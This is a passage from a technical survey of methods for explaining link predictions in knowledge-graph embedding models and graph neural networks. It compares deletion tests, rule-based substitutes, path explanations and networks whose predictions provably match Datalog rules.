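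Gradient Rollback did no better than random choice here. Lawrence and colleagues had found it stronger than CRIAGE on Nations, a graph with 14 entities, where deleting the one fact it chose changed the top answer in 27% of cases, compared with 16% for CRIAGE. In the DistMult results above, CRIAGE did better than Gradient Rollback. A ranking of methods on such a small graph may not carry over to larger ones.

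The first row of the table, random deletion, is the baseline for the others. On FB15k-237, deleting random facts from anywhere in the graph lowered DistMult's MRR from 100 to 68. Few of those facts can have mattered much to the predictions, so most of the drop must come from retraining. The predictions were also chosen because they ranked first in one run, which makes some decline likely in any other run. The most damaging method lowered MRR to 56, so its choice of facts accounts for about 12 of the 44 points lost. On WN18RR, random deletions lowered MRR by only 3 points, and the most damaging choices lowered it by 75.

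Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to density. Entities in WN18RR have few facts, so a prediction may depend on one of them. Entities in FB15k-237 have more, so a prediction probably depends on a group of facts.

Fixing the seeds doesn't remove the problem, as the 35% in the test by Lawrence and colleagues shows. A fairer test would retrain the model several times with the fact and several times without it, compare the averages, and do the same for a random fact. This would take several times as much computation, and it would still describe what the training procedure tends to produce, while the user may have asked about one finished model.

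### Retraining a single vector

Kelpie, by Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, stays closer to the finished model. It freezes everything except one vector and retrains that. To explain why the piano ranks first for Weller, it works as follows:

1. Collect the training facts about Weller and keep the 20 whose other entity is closest to the piano in the graph.
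2. Add a new entity with exactly Weller's facts and a random starting vector. Train only this vector. Rossi and colleagues call the result a mimic.
3. Train a second mimic without a set of facts X.
4. Subtract the piano's rank for the first mimic from its rank for the second. The difference is the relevance of X.
5. Try single facts, then sets of two, three and four, and stop at the first set whose relevance passes a threshold, usually 5.

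Comparing two mimics, rather than one mimic with the original Weller, cancels some of the error that retraining a vector introduces. The search in step 5 needs a shortcut because 20 facts allow 6,195 sets of up to four. Kelpie ranks the sets by the average relevance of their individual facts and tests the highest-ranked first. As the results get worse, it becomes more likely to stop testing sets of that size. It usually needs a few dozen or a few hundred trials, while KernelSHAP, a general method for estimating Shapley values, needed hundreds of thousands for the same predictions.

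Rossi and colleagues ran two tests on 100 correct predictions for each model and graph. In the necessity test, they deleted the explanations and retrained the full model. In the sufficiency test, they copied each explanation to ten other entities, retrained, and checked whether those entities received the same answer. The table gives the change in Hits@1, in percentage points, for ComplEx.

| Method | Necessity: FB15k-237 | Necessity: WN18RR | Necessity: YAGO3-10 | Sufficiency: FB15k-237 | Sufficiency: WN18RR | Sufficiency: YAGO3-10 |
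|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie, up to four facts | −59 | −98 | −96 | +37.7 | +83.4 | +85.8 |
| Kelpie, one fact | −44 | −70 | −87 | +32.0 | +83.4 | +84.7 |
| Data Poisoning | −34 | −75 | −81 | +24.5 | +83.6 | +83.5 |
| CRIAGE | −9 | −18 | −5 | +3.5 | +11.0 | 0.0 |

Data Poisoning shifts the subject's vector in the direction that most lowers the prediction's score, then picks the stored fact about the subject whose score falls furthest. For a small shift, this amounts to comparing the gradients of the prediction's score and each fact's score with respect to that vector, and it requires no retraining. Data Poisoning comes close to one-fact Kelpie on most of these tests and beats it on two.

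Kelpie's clear lead in the necessity test comes from deleting more facts. Its necessary explanations for ComplEx on FB15k-237 contained 3.83 facts on average, close to the limit of four. Rossi and colleagues didn't include random deletions of the same size. They also deleted the explanations for all 100 predictions before retraining, so deletions meant for one prediction may have weakened others.

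Rossi and colleagues tested whether the explanations were longer than necessary by deleting only a random part of each. On FB15k-237 with ComplEx, this lowered Hits@1 by about 36 points, 39% less than the 59 points from deleting the full explanations. The size of the remaining effect suggests that many of the full explanations contained unnecessary facts. The researchers, however, take reductions of this kind as proof that Kelpie mostly finds minimal explanations.

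### Sufficient alone or sufficient for someone else

Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, define the two kinds of explanation without reference to any search method:

- A **necessary explanation** is the smallest non-empty set of training facts that worsens the prediction's rank the most if one removes it and retrains.
- A **sufficient explanation** is the smallest non-empty set of training facts that changes the prediction's rank the least if one retrains on that set alone.

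The smallest explanation can differ from the one that lowers an answer's rank the most. Suppose deleting one fact moves an answer from first place to 16th, and deleting two facts moves it to 31st. Lonardi and colleagues would keep both explanations, because they call one explanation better than another only if it is at least as short and at least as effective, and strictly better in one of those respects.

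Their definition of sufficiency is hard to apply to an ordinary link predictor because vectors trained on only three facts would still be close to random. Some researchers train a graph neural network to imitate the predictor and freeze most of the embeddings. Lonardi and colleagues object that the frozen embeddings already contain information from the rest of the graph, so the prediction doesn't depend on the explanation alone.

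Kelpie's sufficiency test leaves the whole graph in place. It copies facts about one entity to others and measures

(old rank − new rank) / (old rank − 1),

averaged over the other entities, where 1 means that all of them now get the same top answer. For example, adding the false fact that Xi Jinping is president of the USA might lead the predictor to make him American. This measures whether a fact is enough *given everything else in the graph*.

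In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, a small graph records that Paris is in Île-de-France, Île-de-France is in France, and France is in Europe. All three facts together are a sufficient explanation for predicting that Paris is in Europe. Kelpie can return only the first, because it is the only one about Paris. Copying that fact to another city leads to the same prediction for that city because the other two facts are still in the graph, but a user who sees only "Paris is in Île-de-France" doesn't learn that the other two were needed.

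The transfer test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the original prediction. The entity that receives the copied fact has facts of its own, which could outweigh the new one. Xi's links to China, for example, could make a fact that was enough for Barack Obama look insufficient. Lonardi and colleagues add that the test uses ten receiving entities, less than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237, and would be more robust with more.

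### When two facts can each do the job

Rossi and colleagues give Obama's nationality as an example of a prediction with several supports. The graph records that he was president of the USA and that he belonged to the 109th US Congress. Suppose either fact is enough for the predictor to rank the USA first, and that the best competing country has a score of 6. With invented numbers, retraining might give:

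| Deleted facts | Score for the USA | Rank of the USA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9.0 | 1 |
| presidency | 7.5 | 1 |
| Congress | 7.8 | 1 |
| both | 4.0 | 12 |

Deleting either fact alone leaves the USA in first place, so someone who deleted one fact at a time and checked only the rank would conclude that neither fact mattered. The two facts are a necessary explanation only as a pair.

A method that measures scores would do somewhat better, since each deletion lowers the score. But deleting the facts separately lowers it by 1.5 and 1.2, a total of 2.7, while deleting both lowers it by 5.0. A program that adds up the estimated influence of each fact would wrongly predict that the USA keeps a score of 6.3 and stays first. Adding the drops can also overestimate the effect. If a prediction needs two facts together, deleting either one may lower the score as much as deleting both, so the sum would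 count the same drop twice.

Kelpie can test the pair directly, but its search may stop before reaching it. Kelpie tests pairs in order of their facts' average relevance. Both facts here have a relevance of 0 by rank, so any pair with even a slightly positive average goes first. Complete redundancy may be rare enough that this matters little. Kelpie did find a group of redundant facts behind the prediction that the town of Penarth is in Wales. The single-fact methods chose the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, but deleting it changed nothing. Kelpie added the facts that Penarth is in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan, and deleting all three removed the prediction.

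If redundancy is common, necessary explanations should usually be longer than sufficient ones. Rossi and colleagues found this for 12 of 15 combinations of model and graph, although they write that it always holds. For TransE and ConvE on FB15k-237, the sufficient explanations were longer.

*From Latent to Lucid* (2024) treats necessary explanations as the kind that corresponds to faithfulness. In the Obama example, this works only if the method tests the two facts together. Testing one fact at a time would faithfully capture the effect of each deletion but miss both supporting facts.

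### Facts about other entities

Searches also miss facts that they exclude from the start. CRIAGE searches only facts about the object, Kelpie only facts about the subject, and the methods tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues only facts about either. Training spreads the influence of facts much further. If the graph records that Obama was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is in the USA, the second fact may be an essential part of the evidence for his nationality. Kelpie can't return this fact, and its mimics can't show the fact's effect because Honolulu's vector, which the fact helped shape, stays frozen.

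A narrow search can also make explanations longer. Lonardi and colleagues sketch a case in which the explanation uses three facts about the subject, when two facts from a slightly larger neighbourhood would be enough. A user could also miss one central fact that supports several of the others.

### Recent comparisons

Lonardi and colleagues compared four algorithms on 50 test predictions from FB15k-237 that ComplEx had ranked first. They also ran Kelpie with a limit of one fact. The AnyBURL Explainer uses logical rules to choose its fact.

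| Method | Mean number of facts | Mean places lost | MRR after retraining | Still ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 0.58 | 82.1 | 72 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 0.30 | 89.0 | 80 |
| Kelpie, one fact | 1 | 0.28 | 88.2 | 78 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 0.16 | 92.7 | 86 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 0.14 | 97.3 | 96 |

Full Kelpie changed 14 of the 50 predictions, one-fact Kelpie 11 and Data Poisoning 10. One-fact Kelpie, which retrains a vector, and Data Poisoning, which only adjusts it slightly, performed almost equally well with explanations of the same length. Full Kelpie had the largest effect but used almost four times as many facts, so it doesn't beat Data Poisoning by the standard of Lonardi and colleagues.

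This comparison doesn't include random deletion. But CRIAGE dislodged only two predictions, which suggests that retraining alone disturbed few of them, unlike in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test on the same graph. The amount of noise from retraining evidently depends on the setup, as do the results of individual methods. Data Poisoning lowered ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR by 65 points in Rossi and colleagues' version and by 14 in Bhardwaj and colleagues' version.

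The choice of measure can change the conclusion too. Lonardi and colleagues imagine two predictions that both start in second place. One method moves both to third, and another leaves one in second and moves the other to fourth. Both methods lower the predictions by two places in total, but MRR falls to 33 for the first and 38 for the second. Counting places, however, can hide how many predictions changed. CRIAGE's 0.14 is close to the AnyBURL Explainer's 0.16, but the figures in the table are consistent only with CRIAGE changing two predictions, one that fell to second place and one that fell to seventh, while the AnyBURL Explainer changed seven predictions.

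Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *GRainsaCK*, also found no standard way to evaluate these explanations. Their software library runs CRIAGE, Data Poisoning, Kelpie and Kelpie++ under the same conditions. Kelpie++, the successor to Kelpie, summarizes the graph to leave fewer candidate facts. The library also includes the missing baseline, random facts that share the prediction's subject, relation or object. The paper demonstrates the software but doesn't report a comparison of the methods.

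GRainsaCK scores an explanation by whether it helps a language model guess the link predictor's answer, rather than by deletion. The language model gets an incomplete triple, such as (Obama, nationality, ?), and guesses first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. This measures how helpful the explanation is to a reader. "President of the USA" would help anyone guess "USA", whether or not the link predictor relied on that fact.

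### From one link to a query with two

All of these methods explain one predicted triple. Abbasi and Heindorf used CQD-SHAP to divide credit among the atoms of a query, then suggested finding the most influential stored triples. For a query such as ∃P: assoc(t, P) ∧ interacts(P, D), it wouldn't be enough to explain each link separately and combine the two lists.

If a system scores drug d through one fixed protein, with link scores a and b, the product changes after a deletion by about

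b · (change in a) + a · (change in b).

In the earlier example, protein P3 had link scores of 0.5 and 0.9, so a small change in the first link counts almost twice as much as an equal change in the second.

However, deleting a training fact can change which protein is the witness. Suppose a deletion lowers P3's second score from 0.9 to 0.6. The route through P3 then scores 0.30 instead of 0.45, so P2, with 0.36, becomes the witness. The drug's score falls by 0.09, whereas it would fall by 0.15 if P3 remained the witness. One protein can replace another, just as two facts about Obama could replace each other, so a fact that is necessary for a link may not be necessary for the answer. The deletion could also change the scores of P2 and of competing drugs, so a program would have to rerun the whole query to find the drug's new rank.

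A version of Kelpie for such queries could retrain the vectors of the disease, the protein and the drug. Keeping 20 facts for each would raise the number of sets of up to four facts from 6,195 to about 524,000, and facts about the other proteins would still be left out. QTO gives a stored link a score of exactly 1, so deleting that link from the graph changes the answer in two ways, because the look-up fails and the predictor trains without the fact. A researcher could separate these effects by deleting the fact from training while leaving it available for look-up, then doing the reverse.

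## Explaining predicted links with rules and paths

A deletion test might show that a link predictor ranked Japan first for the nationality of the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro because the graph records her birth in Tokyo. The test wouldn't show what connects a birthplace with a nationality. A rule can:

born(X, Z) ∧ located(Z, Y) ⇒ nationality(X, Y).

The body of the rule, before the arrow, lists the conditions to look up in the graph. The head, after the arrow, is the fact that follows from them. With X = Sawashiro, Z = Tokyo and Y = Japan, a reader can check every step. Programs called rule miners search a graph for such rules and give each one a confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct.

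A rule can give the same answer as a link predictor without reflecting how the predictor reached it. Researchers have tried to make rules reflect the predictor's computation by fitting rules to a trained predictor or by restricting the predictor so that it provably follows rules.

### Fitting rules to a predictor's verdicts

Galárraga (2023), in *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, builds a readable substitute for a trained predictor, one relation at a time:

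1. Take a sample of true and false facts for the relation, such as "speaks", and let the predictor score them. A cutoff turns each score into a verdict of true or false.
2. Run the rule miner AMIE on the graph and the verdicts together. The heads of the rules are now verdicts, so a rule might state that people with British nationality are people whom *the predictor* links to English.
3. Keep rules that have a confidence of at least 10% and make at least two correct predictions.
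4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdicts from the rules that apply to each fact. The weight of a rule in this regression is its importance in the explanation.
5. Compare the substitute with the predictor on the 30% of the sample that the fitting didn't use.

Earlier work had mostly used general rules, whose atoms contain only variables. Galárraga also allowed rules that name entities, such as place_of_birth(X, Chicago) ⇒ nationality(X, USA). He fitted some substitutes to the whole sample for a relation, some to clusters of facts with similar embeddings, and some only to facts that share a subject or object with a single prediction.

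The table gives the results on FB15k-237. AUC is the chance that the substitute scores a fact the predictor accepts higher than one the predictor rejects, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MRR measures how well the substitute finds the missing subject of a fact. HolE is another embedding model.

| Predictor | AUC: general rules | AUC: rules naming entities | AUC: the same, near one fact | MRR: general rules | MRR: rules naming entities | MRR: the same, near one fact |
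|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| TransE | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| HolE | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Naming entities in the rules affects AUC most. Fitting near one fact mainly helps find missing subjects, and it lowers AUC for general rules (from 0.71 to 0.64 for ComplEx), probably because general patterns need varied data. Every version found missing objects easily, with an MRR above 0.9, since a person usually has only one or two nationalities, while a country has millions of citizens.

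These averages cover only the relations for which AMIE found usable rules. For ComplEx, general rules covered 18 of the 237 relations and rules that name entities covered 58, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.93 partly compares different relations. Adding clusters raised coverage to 130 relations. On WN18RR and YAGO3-10, AMIE found no general rules, and the substitutes that named entities did much worse than on FB15k-237. For ComplEx and TransE on WN18RR, their AUC was between 0.51 and 0.69.

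The better fit also makes the explanation much longer. For TransE on FB15k-237, the number of rules grew from about 1,000 to 193,000, of which 134,000 had nonzero weights. Nobody can read that many rules, so a user would see only the few with the largest weights, and the AUC of 0.95 doesn't apply to those few alone.

Individual rules can still reveal a problem. One of the highest-ranked rules for ComplEx was profession(X, Author) ⇒ gender(X, male), which suggests that the predictor has reproduced a bias in its data. ComplEx and TransE also seem to rely on different regularities. Of the 47 relations for which ComplEx had global explanations with named entities, only three shared any rules with TransE. But two training runs of the same model can disagree about many predictions, so determining how much of this difference comes from the models themselves would require comparing several runs of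 each.

The substitute and the predictor can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose the predictor infers nationality from where people live, and the substitute uses where they were born. Most people live in the country of their birth, so the two will agree on nearly everyone. They would disagree on someone born in Tokyo who lives in Brooklyn, but a random test sample contains few such people. Galárraga acknowledges that rules of this kind reflect regularities the predictor preserves and don't reveal causality. *From Latent to Lucid* presents a later method that also produces rules for individual predictions, along with similar training examples and analogies, without retraining the predictor.

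### Letting a rule choose the fact to delete

Deleting a fact that a rule depends on provides some of the missing causal evidence. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) introduced the method that Lonardi and colleagues later tested as the AnyBURL Explainer. The rule miner AnyBURL spends 100 seconds learning short rules from the training graph. For each prediction, the method finds the rules that lead to it, picks the one with the highest confidence and deletes the fact in its body. If the body has two facts, it deletes one of them at random. The method does not use the predictor's embeddings, formula or training loss.

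Betz and colleagues compared it with the gradient and similarity methods of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but first they corrected the test. In the earlier test, the evaluators filtered out fewer of the other correct answers after the deletions than before, so the ranks got worse even if the model stayed the same. In one check, MRR fell from 100 to 75.6 with no retraining at all, and to 61.9 with the actual deletions. Much of the fall that random deletions seemed to cause on FB15k-237 was therefore a fault in the measurement and not an effect of retraining. (Betz and colleagues also left out Gradient Rollback, because its inventors had pointed to possible mistakes in the code that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. Its poor results in the earlier comparison may not be its own fault.)

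The next table gives MRR in the corrected test, averaged over five runs. Before the deletions, MRR is 100 for all 100 predictions, so lower values mean the deletions did more damage.

| Deleted fact | WN18RR: DistMult | WN18RR: ConvE | FB15k-237: DistMult | FB15k-237: ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only retrained | 99.2 | 99.8 | 86.5 | 82.1 |
| Random, sharing an entity | 91.6 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 81.8 |
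| Most similar gradients (cosine) | 23.7 | 17.4 | 82.3 | 78.4 |
| Chosen by a rule | 24.4 | 17.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 |

A method that uses no information about the predictor did as well as one that uses its gradients. On WN18RR, this is because many of the predictions concern pairs such as "break" and "breakable", where the graph records that the first word is a related form of the second and the predictor predicts the reverse. The rule relatedForm(Y, X) ⇒ relatedForm(X, Y) has a confidence of 0.92, and deleting the one fact in its body removes nearly all the evidence for the prediction.

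On FB15k-237, even the best deletions lowered the score by only about four or five points more than retraining alone did. Besides Sawashiro's birthplace, the graph records that she lives in Tokyo and that she is a Japanese voice actor, and other rules predict her nationality from each of those two facts. Betz and colleagues found these alternatives by deleting one piece of evidence after another. Many other predictions also had several strong pieces of evidence.

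Deleting a fact tests whether the predictor depends on it, but doesn't test the rule that selected it. If the reversed fact matters to DistMult, that is good evidence that DistMult uses reversed facts, but the gradient method may have chosen the same fact without using a rule. The explanation also depends only on the graph, so it is the same for every predictor and training run and can't explain why one run ranks Japan first for someone and another doesn't.

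### LinkLogic and the Mozart family

Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, stay closer to the trained model. Their method explains a link by moving the embeddings slightly and recording which other links gain or lose score along with it. One of their examples is (Maria Mozart, parent, Leopold Mozart):

1. Add random noise to the vectors for Maria and Leopold, 1,000 times, and compute the score of the parent link each time.
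2. Collect paths of one or two links that start or end at Maria or Leopold. The links need not be in the graph, as long as the predictor scores them highly.
3. Recompute the score of each path for each of the 1,000 noisy versions.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the parent score from the path scores. The weights can't be negative, and a penalty on their size pushes most of them to zero. The paths that keep a positive weight form the explanation.

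The score of a path is the average of −log(1 − f) over its links, where f is the predictor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a link is true. A path with two links at 0.9 scores 2.30. A path with one link at 0.99 and another at 0.1 scores slightly higher, at 2.36, although its second link is probably false. A very high estimate for one link can therefore outweigh a low estimate for another, which could not happen if the score were the product or minimum of the estimates.

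To judge the results, Kumar-Singh and colleagues trained ComplEx on a part of Freebase with 13 relations and built the Parents Benchmark, which lists the paths that count as commonsense reasons for 6,260 parent links. A path through a sibling gets full credit because they define siblings as sharing both parents, while a path through the other parent's spouse gets half because the spouse may be a step-parent. On average, LinkLogic's top-ranked path received about 40% more credit than the top-ranked path from a simple method that ranks paths only by their scores.

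They also measured how much of the variation in the predictor's score the linear model captured on held-out noisy versions. For true facts from all 13 relations, the average was 29%, though it reached 70% for the Mozart link. For false facts it was about 1%, and the method usually returned no paths for them. An average of 29% leaves most of the score's local variation unexplained, which is hard to reconcile with Kumar-Singh and colleagues' description of the fit for true facts as consistently high.

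Some of their experiments changed which paths the method could choose from. When the list included the reversed link, such as (Leopold, child, Maria), that link ranked first for 95% of the parent links they tested. They then removed it from the list but kept the same trained predictor. For the Mozarts, the top path now ran from Maria to her mother Anna and on to Anna's husband, followed by the fact that Leopold was also the father of Wolfgang. Both explanations look sensible, and they explain the same score from the same vectors. A user who saw only the second would not learn that the removed link tracked the score more closely.

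Even the reversed link may not pass a deletion test. ComplEx can learn vectors for "parent" and "child" that give a link and its reverse the same score for any two entities. The two scores would then rise and fall together even for pairs where the graph records neither fact. LinkLogic would have found a true connection between the relations without showing that this particular training fact mattered. Most family links in the data also appear in at least one direction in the training set, so the study provides little evidence about links that the model had to infer.

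### Plausible paths and faithful ones

A high score on the Parents Benchmark shows that the explanations are plausible, meaning that they match what people would accept as reasons. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a predictor may rely on reasons that nobody would accept. In the data without a sibling relation, one of LinkLogic's explanations for Anne Frank's mother included the link (Anne Frank, spouse, Margot Frank), although Margot was Anne's sister. Kumar-Singh and colleagues suspect that the predictor had used "spouse", which also holds in both directions, as a substitute for "sibling". They found ten such cases, and in six of them "spouse" changed to "sibling" after they added that relation and retrained. The benchmark gives no credit for a path that uses a false spouse link, but such a path may be one of the more faithful explanations in the study.

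User studies have the same limit if they ask only which explanation people prefer. The best-known example for paths is the study of PaGE-Link, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2023. They showed participants links that a model had predicted between authors and papers, each with explanations from three methods, and asked which explanation was best. Participants chose PaGE-Link's paths 79% of the time. This result is useful for designing a display, but the participants could not see what the model had computed.

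A more informative study would give people explanations for some predictions and ask them to forecast what the model will do after a change, such as removing one fact. Lonardi and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation should let users answer their own questions, such as whether a chemical reaction would rank lower if the training data lacked another reaction. They add that even a good answer is about the model, not the world. A recorded interaction between two drugs may raise a treatment's score, but only an experiment can show whether the treatment works.

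### Path scores for graph neural networks

Many graph neural networks take the graph's facts as input, so a researcher can test a path's effect on a prediction by deleting the path and running the network again, without the retraining that ComplEx or DistMult would need. This tests only the path's role as input, because deleting the path doesn't undo any influence the same facts had on the network's weights during training.

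GNN-QE builds on NBFNet (*Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, 2021). For (Sawashiro, nationality, ?), NBFNet computes a vector for Japan that combines all the paths between Sawashiro and Japan. To explain the resulting score, it computes the gradient of the score with respect to each link, which measures how much the score would change if that link became slightly stronger or weaker. A path's importance is the sum of its links' gradients, and a beam search finds the most important paths. The network is optimised for accuracy, not for readable paths, and the paper illustrates the paths with examples from FB15k-237.

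Gradients measure the effect of small changes, so they can miss the importance of paths that each support the same answer, like the two facts about Obama's nationality. Suppose two paths each have a strength of 0.99, and the answer's score is 1 − (1 − 0.99)(1 − 0.99) = 0.9999. The gradient for each path is only 0.01, so both look unimportant, although removing both would reduce the score to zero.

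PaGE-Link learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every link near the prediction, instead of reading paths off the gradient. It is trained so that the network still makes the same prediction when the weights scale down its input, and so that high weights lie on short paths that avoid heavily connected entities. The preference for paths keeps the explanation from breaking up into scattered links. Zhang and colleagues tested PaGE-Link on a citation graph and an artificial shopping graph, where they had generated the links to be predicted from known paths. It recovered those paths better than older explanation methods, improving AUC by up to 35%. The known paths show how the data arose, but the network could have learned to predict the links in some other way. If the planted paths are short, a method that prefers short paths also has an advantage in this test.

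Power-Link (*Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, 2024) adapts this idea to knowledge graphs with many relations. It also learns link weights that preserve the prediction, but it replaces the slow search for shortest paths with matrix multiplication, which graphics processors can do quickly. If the weights form a matrix A, each entry of A² covers all the two-step routes between two entities. It multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, so a route with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 adds 0.72. Raising these entries during training favours links that form complete paths. The paper tests the explanations with three numerical measures and a human evaluation.

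Both methods optimise for readable paths, among other things. Their output shows that a readable path *can* support the prediction, which is close to a test of sufficiency. If the network also relied on many weak signals across the graph, both methods would probably omit them.

### Networks that are equivalent to rules

A neural network's reasons can sometimes be recovered. *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2022) presents graph neural networks for which a finite set of rules provably makes the same predictions on every graph. The rules are written in Datalog, a standard language of if–then rules, and a program can generate them from the trained weights.

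The guarantee depends on several restrictions:

- The weights that multiply an entity's own features and those of its neighbours can't be negative.
- Each entity takes the maximum of its neighbours' values, not their sum or average.
- The functions that process these values and turn them into a verdict never decrease when their input increases.

Together, these make the network monotonic. Adding a fact to the graph or merging two entities never removes a prediction. Datalog rules without "not" behave the same way.

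Monotonicity also makes rules easy to check. To test whether a network follows sibling(Y, X) ⇒ sibling(X, Y), one can run it once on a graph whose only fact is sibling(b, a). If it predicts sibling(a, b), it will make the corresponding prediction for any two entities in any graph that contains the matching fact, because additional facts can't undo the prediction. A rule that passes is *sound* for the network, meaning that the network predicts everything that follows from the rule.

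However, the rules can't take every form. The network has a node for each pair of entities that occur together in some fact, and it can predict new relations only between such pairs. It therefore can't learn the rule at the start of this section. If Sawashiro and Japan don't already share a fact, the network can't link them, even when the graph records her birth in Tokyo. For the same reason, it can't learn that a relation such as "located in" is transitive.

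Tena Cucala and colleagues compared their network with AnyBURL and with DRUM, a neural method that learns weighted rules. The test sets had equal numbers of true and false facts, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the four versions of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | AnyBURL | DRUM | Restricted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| NELL-995 | 77.5 | 63.3 | 79.7 |
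| WN18RR | 81.7 | 82.2 | 76.2 |

At least 96% of the network's predictions were correct, but it missed many true facts. On one version of WN18RR, it found only 28% of them. The limit on pairs probably caused most of the misses, since the network found far more when the test contained only entities that already shared a fact.

A complete set of rules can be very large, so Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted only those with one or two atoms in the body. They got 22 rules for one version of WN18RR and over 90,000 for one version of FB15k-237. On average, these short rules found only 1.6% fewer true facts than the network. A user who wants to understand one prediction doesn't need the full list, because the proof of equivalence also shows how to construct a rule that derives that prediction. It is an open question whether such a rule is as short as possible.

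The same study shows that agreement on a single graph can be misleading. AnyBURL produced 2,812 rules for one version of FB15k-237. On the test graph, the network predicted everything that followed from 1,371 of them, but the study showed only 72 to be sound for every graph. Some of the 1,371 may never have applied to the test graph. A substitute of the kind Galárraga fitted could include many such rules and still match the predictor's predictions almost perfectly.

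*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) extended the result to networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' values. Addition lets a network count, so the equivalent rules may need conditions such as "Y and Z are different entities".

### High accuracy without sound rules

The most common networks for this task have no such restrictions. Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, examined R-GCN, a widely used network that allows negative weights. They added the consequences of simple rules, such as "if R(X, Y), then S(X, Y)", to graphs and trained R-GCN on them. On one of these graphs, it classified 99.66% of the test facts correctly, yet they proved that no Datalog rule was sound for the trained network. The result was the same on every other dataset they tried.

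The proof relies on facts that lower a score. Suppose, in a simplified example, that a birthplace adds 5 to the score for a nationality, each award a person has won subtracts 0.1, and the network accepts scores of 2 or more. With 31 awards, the score is 1.9 and the network rejects the prediction. The rule that infers nationality from birthplace fails for that person, so it isn't sound. If some combination of facts can lower the score without limit, every rule with that head is unsound for the same reason, however many conditions its body contains.

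This standard is strict because the graph that breaks the rule may be unrealistic, such as one containing a person with thousands of awards. An R-GCN could follow the birthplace rule for everyone in Freebase and still have no sound rules. The finding rules out a guarantee and shows that test accuracy can't replace one, but it doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the patterns in its data.

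Morris and colleagues also trained a version of R-GCN in which they set every negative weight to zero. The table compares this version with the original. The first two datasets contain added rules, and the others are ordinary benchmarks.

| Dataset | Accuracy: R-GCN | Accuracy: no negative weights | Sound one-condition rules: R-GCN | Sound one-condition rules: no negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
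| WordNet with many added rules | 99.7 | 99.7 | 0 | 24 |
| Freebase with many added rules | 98.9 | 99.7 | 0 | 307 |
| FB15k-237, version 1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 0 | 13,640 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 60.4 | 91.9 | 0 | 26 |
| WN18RR, version 1 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 0 | 7 |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy here. On NELL-995, the restricted network scored over 30 points higher, but this gap probably has more to do with the cutoff between true and false, which Morris and colleagues had to set using very few useful examples. On a measure that doesn't depend on a cutoff, the unrestricted network was slightly ahead on the NELL-995 validation data.

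When the data contain exceptions, users have to choose between a more accurate network and one with provable rules. For another dataset, some of the added rules had the form "if R(X, Y) and *not* S(Y, Z), then T(X, Y)", which a monotonic network can't express. R-GCN reached 89.0% accuracy on this dataset. When training forced more than a quarter of the network's outputs to be monotonic, the number of sound rules with two conditions rose from none to 947, but accuracy fell to 71.1%. With more than half forced to be monotonic, accuracy was 69.6%.

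### Results from 2025

*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removes the limit on which pairs a network can link. Its networks compute a vector for each entity from the facts of the graph, then score any pair of entities with a formula such as DistMult's. The guarantee still holds if the score never falls when numbers in the two entity vectors rise. DistMult, RESCAL and ConvE meet this condition when their parameters can't be negative. TransE can't meet it, because its score falls as a distance grows, and raising a number in the object's vector can increase that distance. ComplEx and RotatE fail for similar reasons.

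On standard benchmarks, these restrictions either lowered accuracy slightly or raised it, and many sound rules emerged. The rules still depend on the choice of scoring formula. DistMult is symmetric, so a network that uses it and follows a rule for parent(X, Y) must also follow the absurd rule that predicts parent(Y, X) from the same facts.

Networks that average the values of neighbouring nodes are much less expressive. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, studied the version without negative weights. Suppose such a network followed the rule "anyone with a colleague who won a Turing Award works in computing". The rule would have to hold for a person with one such colleague and a million who haven't won it. The prizewinner's contribution to the average would be close to zero, so the network must make the same prediction for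 someone whose colleagues have won nothing. The rule therefore reduces to "anyone with a colleague works in computing".

Morris and Horrocks prove that this happens to every rule in a broad class of monotonic rules. For predicted links, the remaining rules are those in which some relations between two entities imply another relation between the same two. Their trained networks did well on the test data but still followed some nonsensical rules, which nobody would have noticed from the accuracy figures. Some of these networks have no equivalent set of rules, even in full first-order logic, because they can learn conditions such as "at least half of the neighbours". Each individual prediction still has a sound rule that explains it, in a richer language than that of the simple monotonic rules.

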